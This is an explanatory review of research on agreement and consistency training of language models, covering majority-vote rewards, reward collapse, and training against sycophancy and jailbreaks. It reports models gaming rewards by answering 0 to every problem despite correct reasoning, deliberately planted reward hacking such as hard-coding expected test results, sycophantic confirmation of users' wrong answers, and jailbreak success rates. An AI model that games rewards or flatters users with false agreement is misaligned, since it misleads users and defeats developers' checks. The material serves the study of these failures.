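Supervised fine-tuning can use the correct answer as the target for every wording of a question. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, did this with multiple-choice questions, using the original wording of each and two paraphrases, one from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To find questions on which wording mattered, Choi tested Llama-3.1-8B on each wording with the options in eight orders, and selected the questions that the model got right in all eight orders for only one or two of the three wordings.

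During training, the model is prompted to restate the question, write a paraphrase and check that the same option is still correct before answering. Like the pseudo-labels in Flip-Flop Consistency, the known answers push the model towards certainty. But a model can't do well on the training questions by repeating a wrong answer or giving the same answer to everything. Success is also more likely because the selected questions are ones Llama had already answered reliably in at least one wording.

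Choi trained three small models and tested them on new questions selected in the same way. On general knowledge, accuracy and consistency rose for all three. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy went from 78.1% to 79.8%, Mistral-7B's from 69.7% to 73.5% and Qwen3-4B's from 80.2% to 82.1%.

In mathematics, Qwen3-4B became both more accurate and more consistent. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 34.4% to 40.5%, but it became slightly less consistent. Llama-3.1-8B became more consistent while its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%, which Choi describes as a possible trade-off between consistency and correctness. Correct training answers evidently don't guarantee higher accuracy on new questions.

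The cause of these changes is uncertain because Choi tested the original models with an ordinary prompt and the trained ones with the prompt that asks for a paraphrase. Writing a paraphrase first could have changed the answers, as it did when Faghih and colleagues had Qwen3 8B reword questions before answering. Testing the original models with the paraphrase prompt would show how much of the change came from training.

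## When agreement training fixes a wrong answer in place

Agreement training can make a wrong answer permanent if five things are true:

1. On some questions, the model's most common answer is wrong.
2. Training rewards the most common answer whether or not it is right.
3. The reward makes that answer more probable.
4. The change carries over to wordings that weren't in the training data.
5. Afterwards, variation in the model's answers no longer reveals the error.

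Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with *majority-vote rewards*, which researchers developed to train models on mathematics without an answer key. The model answers each question several times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. This rewards agreement between answers to the same wording of a question, not between answers to different wordings, so it tests the claim about new wordings only indirectly.

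### How often the majority is wrong

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, gives the figures as 25.85% of questions on MATH-500 and 73.33% on AIME 2024 (22 of 30 problems). In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) drew 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem from Qwen3-4B-Base and found that the majority was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems.

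These models are small, and a stronger model's majority answer would be wrong on fewer of the same questions. But developers gain little from training a model on questions it already answers reliably, so training sets tend to include questions that are difficult for it.

Some majority answers marked wrong are actually correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 16.4% of a model's "wrong" answers proved correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the checking program didn't recognise an equivalent answer. If the same share of the AIME majorities marked wrong were correct, about 61% of the AIME majorities would still be wrong.

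### Wrong labels and wrong rewards

A majority-vote reward is not based on the correct answer, but it can still be right most of the time, even when most majority answers are wrong.

Suppose a model answers ten times, giving Sydney twice and eight other cities once each, including Canberra. Sydney becomes the label. The two Sydney answers get a reward they shouldn't, and Canberra misses one it should get. The other seven answers correctly get nothing, so seven of the ten rewards are right. If a wrong majority answer has a vote share of v and the right answer has a share of c, then

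reward accuracy = 1 − v − c

When the majority is right, every reward is right.

Gupta and Joshi describe a run of *test-time reinforcement learning*, which trains a model on the same unlabelled questions it has to answer. At the start, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct. These figures imply that, on the questions with wrong labels, only about 13% of the samples gave either the wrong majority answer or the right answer, and the rest gave other wrong answers.

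This protection depends on wrong answers differing from one another. If six of the ten answers were Sydney and four were Canberra, all ten would get the wrong reward. Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in Althoubi's experiments, and multiple-choice questions have few wrong answers to choose from.

A high reward accuracy can also understate the effect of the wrong rewards. GRPO, described in the previous section, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If only the two Sydney answers in a group of ten are rewarded, each gets a weight of +2 and each of the others gets −0.5. The two wrongly rewarded answers therefore have as much total weight as the other eight.

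### How a wrong majority grows

Once a wrong answer becomes the label, training makes it more common, so it is more likely to win the next vote. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* gives a formal account of this loop. Let p be the probability of the majority answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If each round of training reached its optimum, the new probability would be

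p × k / (p × k + 1 − p), where k = e^(1/β)

With k = 2, a model that slightly prefers Sydney would change as follows:

| Rounds of training | Sydney | Canberra | Other cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% | 7% |

Canberra starts only five points behind but loses about three quarters of its probability in three rounds. Real training moves only part of the way in each step. The paper proves that the probability of the initial majority answer still converges to 1, as long as the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more probable.

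The error can then be hard to undo. GRPO updates a model using differences between rewards within a group of samples, so the model learns nothing from a question when every sample gets the same reward. If a developer later used GRPO to reward the correct answer to the same question, a model that always answered Sydney would get zero for every sample. Its answer could change only through training on other questions.

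The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. They rewarded low entropy instead of agreement with the majority vote, but this also favours answers the model already prefers. On 22 of the problems, training only made the model more certain of its original answer, right or wrong. On the other three, it corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong.

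The same process strengthens right answers when the majority is right, and in many experiments this effect is at first larger than the strengthening of wrong answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on three sets of problems in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). The model's average accuracy on three unseen tests peaked at about double its level before training. On two of the training sets, MATH and past AIME problems, this peak essentially matched the one reached by training on the true answers.

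### The model that answered 0

On the third set, DAPO, which has about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. The reward jumped at about the same time. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with majority-vote rewards, and by step 846 the model gave 0 as its final answer to every problem. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed, then answered 0. Asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both answers got the full reward of 1.0 because all the other samples had the same final answer.

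*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar case in mathematics. A model trained on majority votes worked out that 109 + 33 = 142, then gave the answer as 0 in the next sentence. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* had warned in 2025 that a model could earn reward from majority voting by answering 0 to every mathematics problem.

A model that gives every question the same answer earns the maximum reward, and Shafayat and colleagues point out that this may be easier to learn than solving the problems.

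The convergence theorem doesn't predict this outcome. Under the theorem, each question converges on its *initial* majority answer, and 0 is unlikely to have been the model's initial majority answer for the mass of sucrose. The theorem assumes that majorities never change, but here they must have changed. It also treats each question separately, whereas a model uses the same weights for all of them and can learn one habit that raises its reward on every question.

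Reward accuracy can fall for either reason. Gupta and Joshi report that in one majority-vote run from *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 in about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. This could happen without the majority answer to any question changing. If the majority answer was right on 48% of questions from the start, reward accuracy would begin above 0.48 because the wrong answers were scattered, and would fall to 0.48 as the model settled on one answer to each question.

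A fall to almost zero needs another explanation, because the model has also lost the majority answers that were right. The researchers measured how many steps this took in seven models, counting a model as collapsed when its reward accuracy dropped below 1%. Collapse took between 14 and 195 steps with settings chosen to speed it up, and about 1,000 steps in their main experiment with the most stable settings they could find.

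Collapse doesn't always happen. When the same researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of different sizes, training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but the model learned to exploit the reward with 512 or more. The starting model also matters. Rahman and colleagues got lasting gains from majority votes only with a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. A small Llama model also improved, but only after they had trained it on worked reasoning, and it improved more if they had first trained it on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

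A developer can catch a model that always answers 0 by asking it a few questions with known answers. A model that has become certain of a wrong answer to one question in 50 would be much harder to catch. The collapses show how far the reward can diverge from the truth, but they are weaker evidence that ordinary errors become permanent.

### Why wrong votes can give useful updates

One experiment in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* seems to contradict the whole argument. The researchers trained a model only on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the labels were right and the model was converging on the wrong answers, yet its accuracy on two other sets of competition problems rose.

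Wilson and colleagues explain how this can happen. For each question, the rewards determine a *gradient*, the direction in which changing the model's weights would most increase the reward. Training adds up the gradients for a batch of questions and changes the weights once. With batches of ordinary size, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, and the effect of many wrong labels depends on whether their errors point in the same direction.

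The reasoning resembles the argument in test theory for lengthening a test. Gradients from true answers have something in common, so their sum grows roughly in proportion to the number of questions, B. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with √B. Wilson and colleagues call the part of the update that points away from the true direction *misdirection*. Its size R, relative to the true update, is given by

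R² = ε × (s²/t²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ] / [1 + (B − 1)τ]

Here ε is the share of labels that are wrong, s is the typical size of the errors, and t is the typical size of the true gradients. The average alignment between the errors on different questions is ρ, and the average alignment between true gradients is τ.

Suppose half the labels are wrong, the errors are as large as the true gradients, and τ is 0.022, about what the researchers measured in Qwen3-4B-Base on questions with a right majority. The misdirection is then:

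| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Errors as aligned as the true gradients (ρ = 0.022) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

A larger batch removes nearly all the misdirection from unrelated errors, but almost none of it from errors that share a direction.

To compare the training effects of majority votes and true answers, the researchers computed gradients for five models, using both kinds of label on identical samples. They split the questions into halves and measured the cosine between the gradients from the two halves, which is 1 when the gradients have the same direction. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the cosine was 0.600 between majority-label and true-answer gradients, and 0.606 between true-answer gradients from the two halves. To estimate the match without noise from the choice of questions, they used the correction for attenuation from test theory.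 The corrected cosines for the five models were all between 0.99 and 1.02, so on average the two kinds of label produced gradients in the same direction.

They also flipped some of the true rewards on purpose. Flipping 20% at random left the direction of the update unchanged, with a corrected cosine of 1.01. When they instead flipped 20% by response length, rejecting the longest correct responses and accepting the shortest incorrect ones, the cosine fell to 0.29. When they flipped 31% this way, the cosine was negative, so the update would on average have made the model worse.

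Training gave similar results. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The combined update still favoured the right answer on 82% of them, almost entirely because of the gradients from other questions. The majority answer was also wrong at the start on 66 hard problems that the model didn't train on. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as would change through resampling alone.

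This is good evidence that not every wrong majority grows. In a large and varied batch, what the model learns from other questions can outweigh a wrong label. But several features of the experiment limit how far the result generalizes.

The comparison of gradients left out questions on which the samples were all right or all wrong, because rewarding true answers gives no gradient there. This removed 92 of 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base. Some of those must have been questions that the model never answered correctly but on which majority votes could still reward a wrong answer. The loop should do the most damage on these questions.

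The training runs also lasted only twenty steps, well short of the 400 to 600 after which Shafayat and colleagues saw collapse. Over nine steps of their run, Wilson and colleagues found that errors from different steps were slightly aligned, so the errors accumulated a little faster than unrelated ones would. The researchers expect majority votes to fail when many questions share a misconception or when a model trains on the same questions repeatedly, but they didn't test this.

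Even over 20 steps, the model improved more with rewards based on true answers than with rewards based on its own majority vote. On MATH-500, the share of problems where the majority answer was right rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with true-answer rewards. The accuracy of a single answer rose by similar amounts, 23.7 points with majority-vote rewards and 26.2 with true-answer rewards. Majority-vote training thus mostly brought the model's single answers into line with its existing majority vote, as in the 100-question example in the previous section.

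Two other experiments used the model's own errors as labels for a known share of questions. Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels replaced, while Llama models did worse once 50% were replaced. In a study described by Gupta and Joshi, the loss in accuracy grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% of the labels wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. Another study in their survey found that reversing the rewards on a random 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final score on MATH-500 only from 75.85% to 72.02%. Wrong answers that the model already favours seem to do more harm than random errors, though the studies used different methods.

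A developer who looks only at average accuracy could also conclude that training worked when the model has become worse on some questions. In the experiment with 32 problems, the model improved elsewhere while becoming certain of wrong answers to the problems it trained on. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which three models lost 21.6% of problems during majority-vote training and newly learned only 0.7%, though their average accuracy stayed level or rose.

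### Adding outside evidence

If the damage occurs because the reward doesn't depend on whether answers are true, even a small amount of outside evidence should reduce it. Several experiments have tested this.

*Early stopping* uses outside evidence to choose when training ends. Shafayat and colleagues suggest checking the model on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the version that does best. This avoids the collapse but leaves the reward unchanged, so it doesn't correct any wrong answers the model has already learned to give consistently.

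Correct labels for some training questions have a more direct effect. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. That would make sense if labels help mainly where the model's consensus is misleading.

Another method rewards the majority answer only if a computer can verify a proof of it in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs. Gupta and Joshi report that this performed as well as training on true answers for three models. In one case, the averages over nine benchmarks were 35.40 and 35.56, respectively.

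Liao and colleagues use a tool to weight the vote among sampled answers. A second language model turns the reasoning behind each answer into a short Python program and runs it. If the program's output matches the answer, that answer gets extra votes. Suppose six samples answer 12 and four answer 15, which is correct. A confirmed answer counts as three votes and an unconfirmed one as a single vote. If the check confirms one of the 12s and three of the 15s, 12 gets 5 + 3 = 8 votes and 15 gets 1 + 9 = 10, so the label changes from wrong to right.

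They compared tool-weighted voting with ordinary majority-vote training on five models and three benchmarks, and tool-weighted voting did better in all 15 cases. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 20.8%, compared with 15.8% under majority-vote training. On MATH-500 the difference was only 1.6 points, less than the variation between runs. The gains tended to be larger on harder problems, where wrong majorities are more common.

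Gupta and Joshi report that only 25 to 39% of the answers the tool confirmed were correct, and that discarding the unconfirmed answers made the results worse. The check could still help if the wrong answers it confirms differ from each other, since the extra votes would be split among them.

By contrast, methods that add no outside evidence delay collapse but can't correct a consensus that is systematically wrong. Together, these results support the claim that the harm comes from the missing connection to the truth. But a Python program can't check that Canberra is the capital of Australia, so for factual questions the outside evidence would have to come from a document, a database or a person.

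### From repeated samples to different wordings

The convergence theorem extends easily to training that pools votes from several wordings. Every wording then has the same label, as in Flip-Flop Consistency, and the formula for the majority answer's growth applies to each wording separately.

Pooling answers across wordings should reduce the number of wrong majorities, because correct answers to the other wordings can outnumber an error that depends on one wording. It doesn't help with errors that occur under every wording, which were common in the study of financial questions described earlier.

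Zhang and colleagues tested majority-vote training across different wordings of the same problem. They had a 32-billion-parameter model rephrase each mathematics problem, then used the majority answer to each version as the training label for the other. If the majority answer is 12 for the original and 15 for the rephrased version, each version is trained towards the other's answer instead of reinforcing its own. But if both versions yield the same wrong answer, the method rewards it, just as ordinary majority voting does.

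Swapping labels kept training stable on the MATH problems, where ordinary majority voting collapsed, but training still collapsed on the DAPO problems. The researchers suggest that the MATH problems may be easier to rephrase in varied ways.

Much of the improvement on MATH may have come simply from training on more wordings. For Qwen3-8B-Base, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was:

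| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original questions, own majority | 58.6% |
| Original and rephrased questions, each with its own majority | 59.8% |
| Original and rephrased questions, with labels swapped | 60.3% |

Another version of the method took its labels from a slowly updated copy of the model and remained stable on both sets. The slow updates make it harder for the model to drift towards a single answer such as 0, but the copy starts with the same wrong majority answers as the model.

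It is less certain whether a wrong answer spreads to wordings outside the training data. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Wilson and colleagues found that a small training step on one question changed the output for that question only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step on a different question did. Training on one wording is therefore very likely to affect others. But a wrong answer to one problem is rarely relevant to another, so much of what transfers between unrelated questions must be general, such as a way of reasoning or formatting.

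The habit of answering 0 clearly spreads to new questions, so it presumably spreads to new wordings too. For a specific error such as naming Sydney, a better test would be to train the model on a wrong majority answer under some wordings and then ask the question in others. To be useful, agreement training has to carry right answers over to wordings that developers didn't anticipate. If it does, it probably carries wrong answers over as well.

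Majority-vote rewards may also work less well for other questions than the evidence from mathematics suggests. Mathematics problems usually have an enormous number of possible wrong answers, which keeps reward accuracy high, but some questions have only two or four options. If a model chooses the same wrong option half the time and the right one 30% of the time, only 20% of the rewards are correct. Many of the datasets used for agreement training across wordings have only a few possible answers per question.

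### Whether variation still reveals the error

If training makes a wrong answer unanimous, asking the model again can't expose the error. Wilson and colleagues measured the early stages of this change. The average majority-vote reward equals the majority answer's average vote share, so subtracting accuracy from it shows how overconfident the vote is. This gap grew from 0.09 to 0.15 in the run with majority-vote rewards but stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 in the run with true answers. Some loss of useful variation therefore seems to come from the majority-vote reward itself rather than from reinforcement learning in general. The measurement covers one model over 20 steps, and an average gap doesn't measure how well the remaining variation ranks right answers above wrong ones.

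A model's text can keep varying after its answers have stopped varying. The collapsed model that Shafayat and colleagues examined wrote almost random words before giving its standard answer, so the entropy of its text would have been high, while semantic entropy, calculated from the final answers, would have been close to zero. A monitor that tracks only text entropy could miss the collapse.

The reasoning may also still contain evidence of an error. In the sucrose solution, for example, the model visibly calculated 68.4 grams and then answered 0. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* uses such evidence as a training signal. At each step of the reasoning, it measures the probability the model assigns to each final answer that appeared among its samples. In correct solutions, the solution's own final answer tends to be the most probable from early on, while in incorrect ones the leading answer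 changes more often and settles later. Rewarding solutions that settle early, with an added bonus for exploration, brought Llama-3.2-3B to 51.2% on MATH, close to the 51.8% it reached when trained on true answers.

This signal depends on having different final answers to compare. Once every sample gives 0, there is no other answer to measure each step against, so the method would have to prevent the collapse before then. It also needs reasoning that points away from the wrong answer. A model that has learned to answer that Sydney is the capital may write only "Sydney", or give reasons that support it. A majority-vote reward doesn't score stated confidence, so the model's confidence could still be low, but its answers would show no sign of doubt.

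## Which faults survive agreement training

Agreement training can change a model's answers to particular questions and also its general habits, such as *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In 2024 and 2025, researchers reduced sycophancy by training models to answer the same way whether or not the user had suggested an answer. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied the same methods to models they had deliberately made sycophantic, and sycophancy usually rose. They attribute the difference to the training target, which is the model's own answer to the prompt without the suggestion.

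### Training a model to ignore a cue

Chua, Rees and colleagues introduced *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT) in a 2024 paper, *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. The method needs no correct answers. They ask a model a multiple-choice question with no hint (the *clean* prompt) and record its response. They then add a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B (the *wrapped* prompt), and train the model to give the recorded response to that prompt too. The hint points to a random option, so the model learns to ignore the hint rather than always reject the option it suggests.

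Chua and colleagues measured the effect by comparing how often the model chose a particular wrong answer with and without a hint towards it. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the difference was 23 percentage points before training and 3 afterwards. As a control, they trained the model on its own answers to clean prompts, which lowered the difference only to 16. Eight other biases that weren't in the training data fell from 43% to 27% on average. The model's tendency to change a correct answer when asked "Are you sure?" fell from 50% to 17%. But when two options swapped places, it changed its choice 49% of the time, compared with 51% before training. They suggest that this bias is harder to remove because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to ignore.

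Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested BCT on newer models and introduced *activation consistency training* (ACT). ACT works on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. It minimizes

loss = average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

where h is the activations of the model in training and h₀ is those of the original model. The average covers every layer and the stretch of text that ends both prompts. ACT doesn't train the model on any written answer.

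Irpan and colleagues then suggested wrong answers to questions from MMLU and counted how often each model chose them:

| Model | Before training | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.1% | 38.3% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29.6% | 20.0% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.9% | 26.0% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.2% | 20.5% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0% | 10.8% | 13.3% |

Only Gemini's small improvement under ACT could easily be due to chance. Accuracy on the unmodified questions changed by 2.5 points or less.

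Neither method teaches the model which answer is right. If it answers clean prompts correctly with probability c and wrapped prompts correctly with probability w, perfectly successful training would change its accuracy on wrapped prompts by

c − w

Suppose a model is right on 80% of clean prompts and 50% of wrapped prompts, in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Agreement training could raise its accuracy on wrapped prompts to 80%, but the model would still be wrong on 20% of both kinds. If it were right on only 30% of clean prompts, the same training would lower its accuracy on wrapped prompts from 50% to 30%.

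*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports the pattern this formula predicts. In this version, the model answers the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy that sees the clean prompt scores each token of the answer. Averaged over three models, the rate of sycophantic answers fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for BCT. Accuracy rose on prompts with a misleading suggestion and stayed about the same on prompts without one. Han and colleagues note that the method adds no knowledge, so it needs a clean prompt on which the frozen copy already behaves well.

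BCT doesn't push a model towards certainty the way training on its majority answer does. Chua and colleagues sampled the target responses at a temperature of 1, so a model that answers "Canberra" to a clean prompt 60% of the time gets "Canberra" as its target about 60% of the time. However, after reading Gemini's replies to harmful requests, Irpan and colleagues suspected that BCT makes responses less varied than ACT does.

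### Four planted faults

Irpan and colleagues warned that a model that behaves badly on clean prompts could learn to behave badly everywhere. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, studied this risk by fine-tuning seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to create 108 faulty versions. They measured each fault before and after applying one of seven training methods.

| Fault | Training that planted it | Test | Average rate before agreement training |
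|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Examples of getting a high score without doing the task properly | 24 tasks, including coding problems where the model can hard-code the expected results | 76.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | Subtly risky financial advice | 56 open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world | 18.0% |
| Spurious correlation | Restaurant reviews in which mentioning "ambiance" goes with a good rating | 4,279 reviews that break this pattern | 40.3% |
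| Sycophancy | Arithmetic problems in which the model confirms users' correct answers | The same kind of problem with users' wrong answers | 77.6% |

*Emergent misalignment* is harmful behavior across many subjects that results from training on a narrow one.

The sycophancy test also tests truthfulness. In one example, the user thinks the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 and asks whether that is right. The correct answer is 6, so a model that agrees asserts something false. In the training data, which has about 20 examples, the user is always right, so the model never sees a wrong answer confirmed. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues devised this kind of data in *Selective Generalization* and found that a small Gemma model still learned to confirm wrong answers. The habit spread to other mathematics and, less strongly, to questions about capital cities and medical advice.

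Azarbal and colleagues counted a false reply as sycophantic only if the model gave the right answer when asked directly. Africa and Mani counted every agreement with a wrong answer, so their rate may include false replies from a model that couldn't do the arithmetic.

Besides BCT and ACT, they tested five methods that produce answers for the model to train on:

- *Self-confidence* samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
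- *Diverse decoding* generates three answers in different ways and keeps the one that a separate ranking model scores highest.
- *Multi-view consistency* asks for an answer in three formats and keeps the ordinary one if it matches at least one of the others.
- *Self-refinement* has the model draft an answer and then improve it.
- *Self-rewarding* has the model score its own answer from 0 to 5 and includes the score in the training text.

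Only multi-view consistency, BCT and ACT compare a model's responses to different prompts, so the other four are agreement training only in a loose sense.

The average changes for the models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
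| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |

Across all methods and model sizes, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs, emergent misalignment in 72%, the spurious correlation in 50% and sycophancy in only 25%. (Africa and Mani report 602 runs, but their totals by fault add up to 682, apparently because the smaller figure counts 80 runs for BCT and ACT together when each had 80.)

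Results varied widely between runs. Sycophancy fell in only two of the 20 ACT runs, which is very unlikely to be chance, and in seven of the 20 BCT runs, which could be chance. Runs with no change are counted with those in which sycophancy rose. This may make sycophancy look more likely to rise than it was, since some models probably agreed with nearly every wrong answer from the start, so theirs had little room to rise.

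The large falls under BCT and ACT may partly reflect damage to the models. Average accuracy on MMLU was 26% after BCT and 28% after ACT, close to chance, compared with about 52% after the other methods. These figures are uncertain because the paper's averages by model don't match its averages by method. But a model that can no longer write working code would have trouble cheating on a coding test, so a fall in reward hacking doesn't necessarily mean it has become more honest. Irpan and colleagues saw no comparable loss of accuracy with the same two methods.

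### Choosing the highest-scoring answer

Africa and Mani also worked out when choosing among a model's answers should strengthen a fault. Suppose a method draws k answers to a prompt, gives each a score s and trains the model on the highest-scoring one. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault. The selected answer then shows it with probability

E[η(highest of k scores)]

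where E is the average over possible draws. The highest of several scores tends to be higher than a single score. If η rises with the score, choosing the top answer therefore makes the fault more common, and a larger k makes it more common still. If η falls with the score, the fault becomes rarer.

For example, suppose half of a model's replies to a user's wrong answer get a high score and half get a low one. The model agrees with the user in 80% of the high-scoring replies and 40% of the low-scoring ones, or 60% overall. If the model writes three replies and the highest-scoring one is selected, there is a 7/8 chance that it is a high-scoring reply, so it agrees with the user 7/8 × 80% + 1/8 × 40% = 75% of the time. This would fall to 45% if the two rates were reversed, and would stay at 60% if both rates were 60%.

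Africa and Mani found that η was nearly flat in most cases. When they sorted answers into ten groups by score, the fault rate usually differed by less than 10 points between groups. For diverse decoding and reward hacking in the 70B instruction-tuned Llama, the rate ranged from 47% to 56%. With a curve this flat, choosing the best-scoring answer could change the fault rate in the training data by only a few points, which is too little to explain results such as the average fall of 27.7 points in the smaller models.

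Choosing among answers also wasn't necessary to reduce reward hacking. In Llama 3.1 8B, two of the three methods tested worked best with a single answer per prompt, and the third worked nearly as well with one answer as with four, its best setting. The proposition also doesn't apply to BCT or ACT, which don't choose among answers and had the largest effects on several faults.

Africa and Mani suggest instead that most of the change comes from training a model on its own generated text. To test this, they ran a control called *greedy self-training*, in which the model writes one answer to each prompt at temperature zero and then trains on it. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points on average, a larger drop than under three of the label-producing methods, though not by a statistically clear margin. Emergent misalignment fell by 0.8 points. Training on self-generated text can evidently weaken some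 planted faults even when no answers are compared.

Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points in the control but rose under four of the five label-producing methods. Africa and Mani infer that choosing or revising answers contributes to the rise. That inference is hard to reconcile with the flat curves, which they also found for sycophancy. Most of the comparisons are also statistically weak, and several change the temperature as well, so they don't isolate the effect of choosing answers.

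Multi-view consistency and the control both train on the model's answers at temperature zero, so comparing them avoids the temperature problem. The difference is that multi-view consistency discards answers that don't match the one given in another format. In matched runs, it raised sycophancy by 7.2 points more than the control did (p = 0.042). This is the study's most direct evidence that filtering for agreement can make a model more likely to confirm falsehoods, but one such result among five comparisons could be due to chance.

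### Stable and brittle faults

Africa and Mani think sycophancy tends to survive because it is a stable habit, whereas reward hacking is brittle. A sycophantic model does much the same thing each time, praising and confirming the user's answer. A reward-hacking model might repeat the same question in one answer to raise a count and try to guess the test cases in another. Training for agreement would then reinforce recurring behavior and weaken varied behavior, much as it can strengthen a repeated wrong answer at the expense of scattered ones. This could explain why the two faults started at almost the same rate but moved in opposite directions, which the starting rate alone would not predict.

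The evidence for this explanation is limited. Africa and Mani compared the training answers that 8B and 70B Llama models produced for the same prompts. The KL divergence between the two models' answers was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This indicates that different models hack in different ways, but the explanation requires a single model's hacking to change with the prompt.

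Some other results don't fit the explanation well either. Treating every review that mentions ambiance as positive seems at least as stable a habit as flattery, yet this spurious correlation fell in half of the runs. In the 70B models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23.0 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently, but they didn't test this, and the ten runs cover only two models with one random seed each. A better test would be to reword each prompt before training, measure how often the fault appears under every wording, and see whether this predicts how much the fault changes.

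### When the clean answer is already bad

BCT and ACT can't remove a fault that is already in their training target. In the sycophancy experiments by Irpan and colleagues, the clean prompt was a plain question, so the model had no user opinion to agree with. Africa and Mani argue that their models were so sycophantic that the models' answers to clean prompts often contained the fault, which training then reinforced.

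For harmful requests, Irpan and colleagues made sure the target was good by keeping only cases in which the model refused a plain request but complied with a disguised version of it. After BCT on these cases, the share of disguised requests that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, provide stronger evidence that the target matters, because they also planted a fault. They fine-tuned three models on harmful data paired with a particular instruction, so that the models misbehaved with the instruction and almost never without it. They then applied BCT, using the models' answers without the instruction as targets, and misbehavior fell to nearly zero even when the instruction was present. BCT can therefore remove a planted fault if the model's answers without the instruction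 are good.

Africa and Mani's example of sycophancy training fits their explanation less well. The clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and in the wrapped prompt the user claims that it is 14. The clean prompt contains no claim to confirm, so its answer can't be sycophantic. If the model correctly answered 7, training on that answer should have made it more likely to correct the user. Perhaps the clean answers were wrong for some other reason, or the training damaged the models, as the low MMLU scores suggest. Checking how often the clean answers were correct would help settle this.

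Planted faults may also be easier to remove than ordinary ones. Africa and Mani planted reward hacking by fine-tuning with LoRA on about 1,000 examples, and later training may easily overwrite such a recent and narrow change. A model that names the wrong capital because many documents repeated the error has been trained on that error far more, so it might be harder to remove. The behavior of a planted fault is therefore a poor guide to whether agreement training would make an ordinary one more common.

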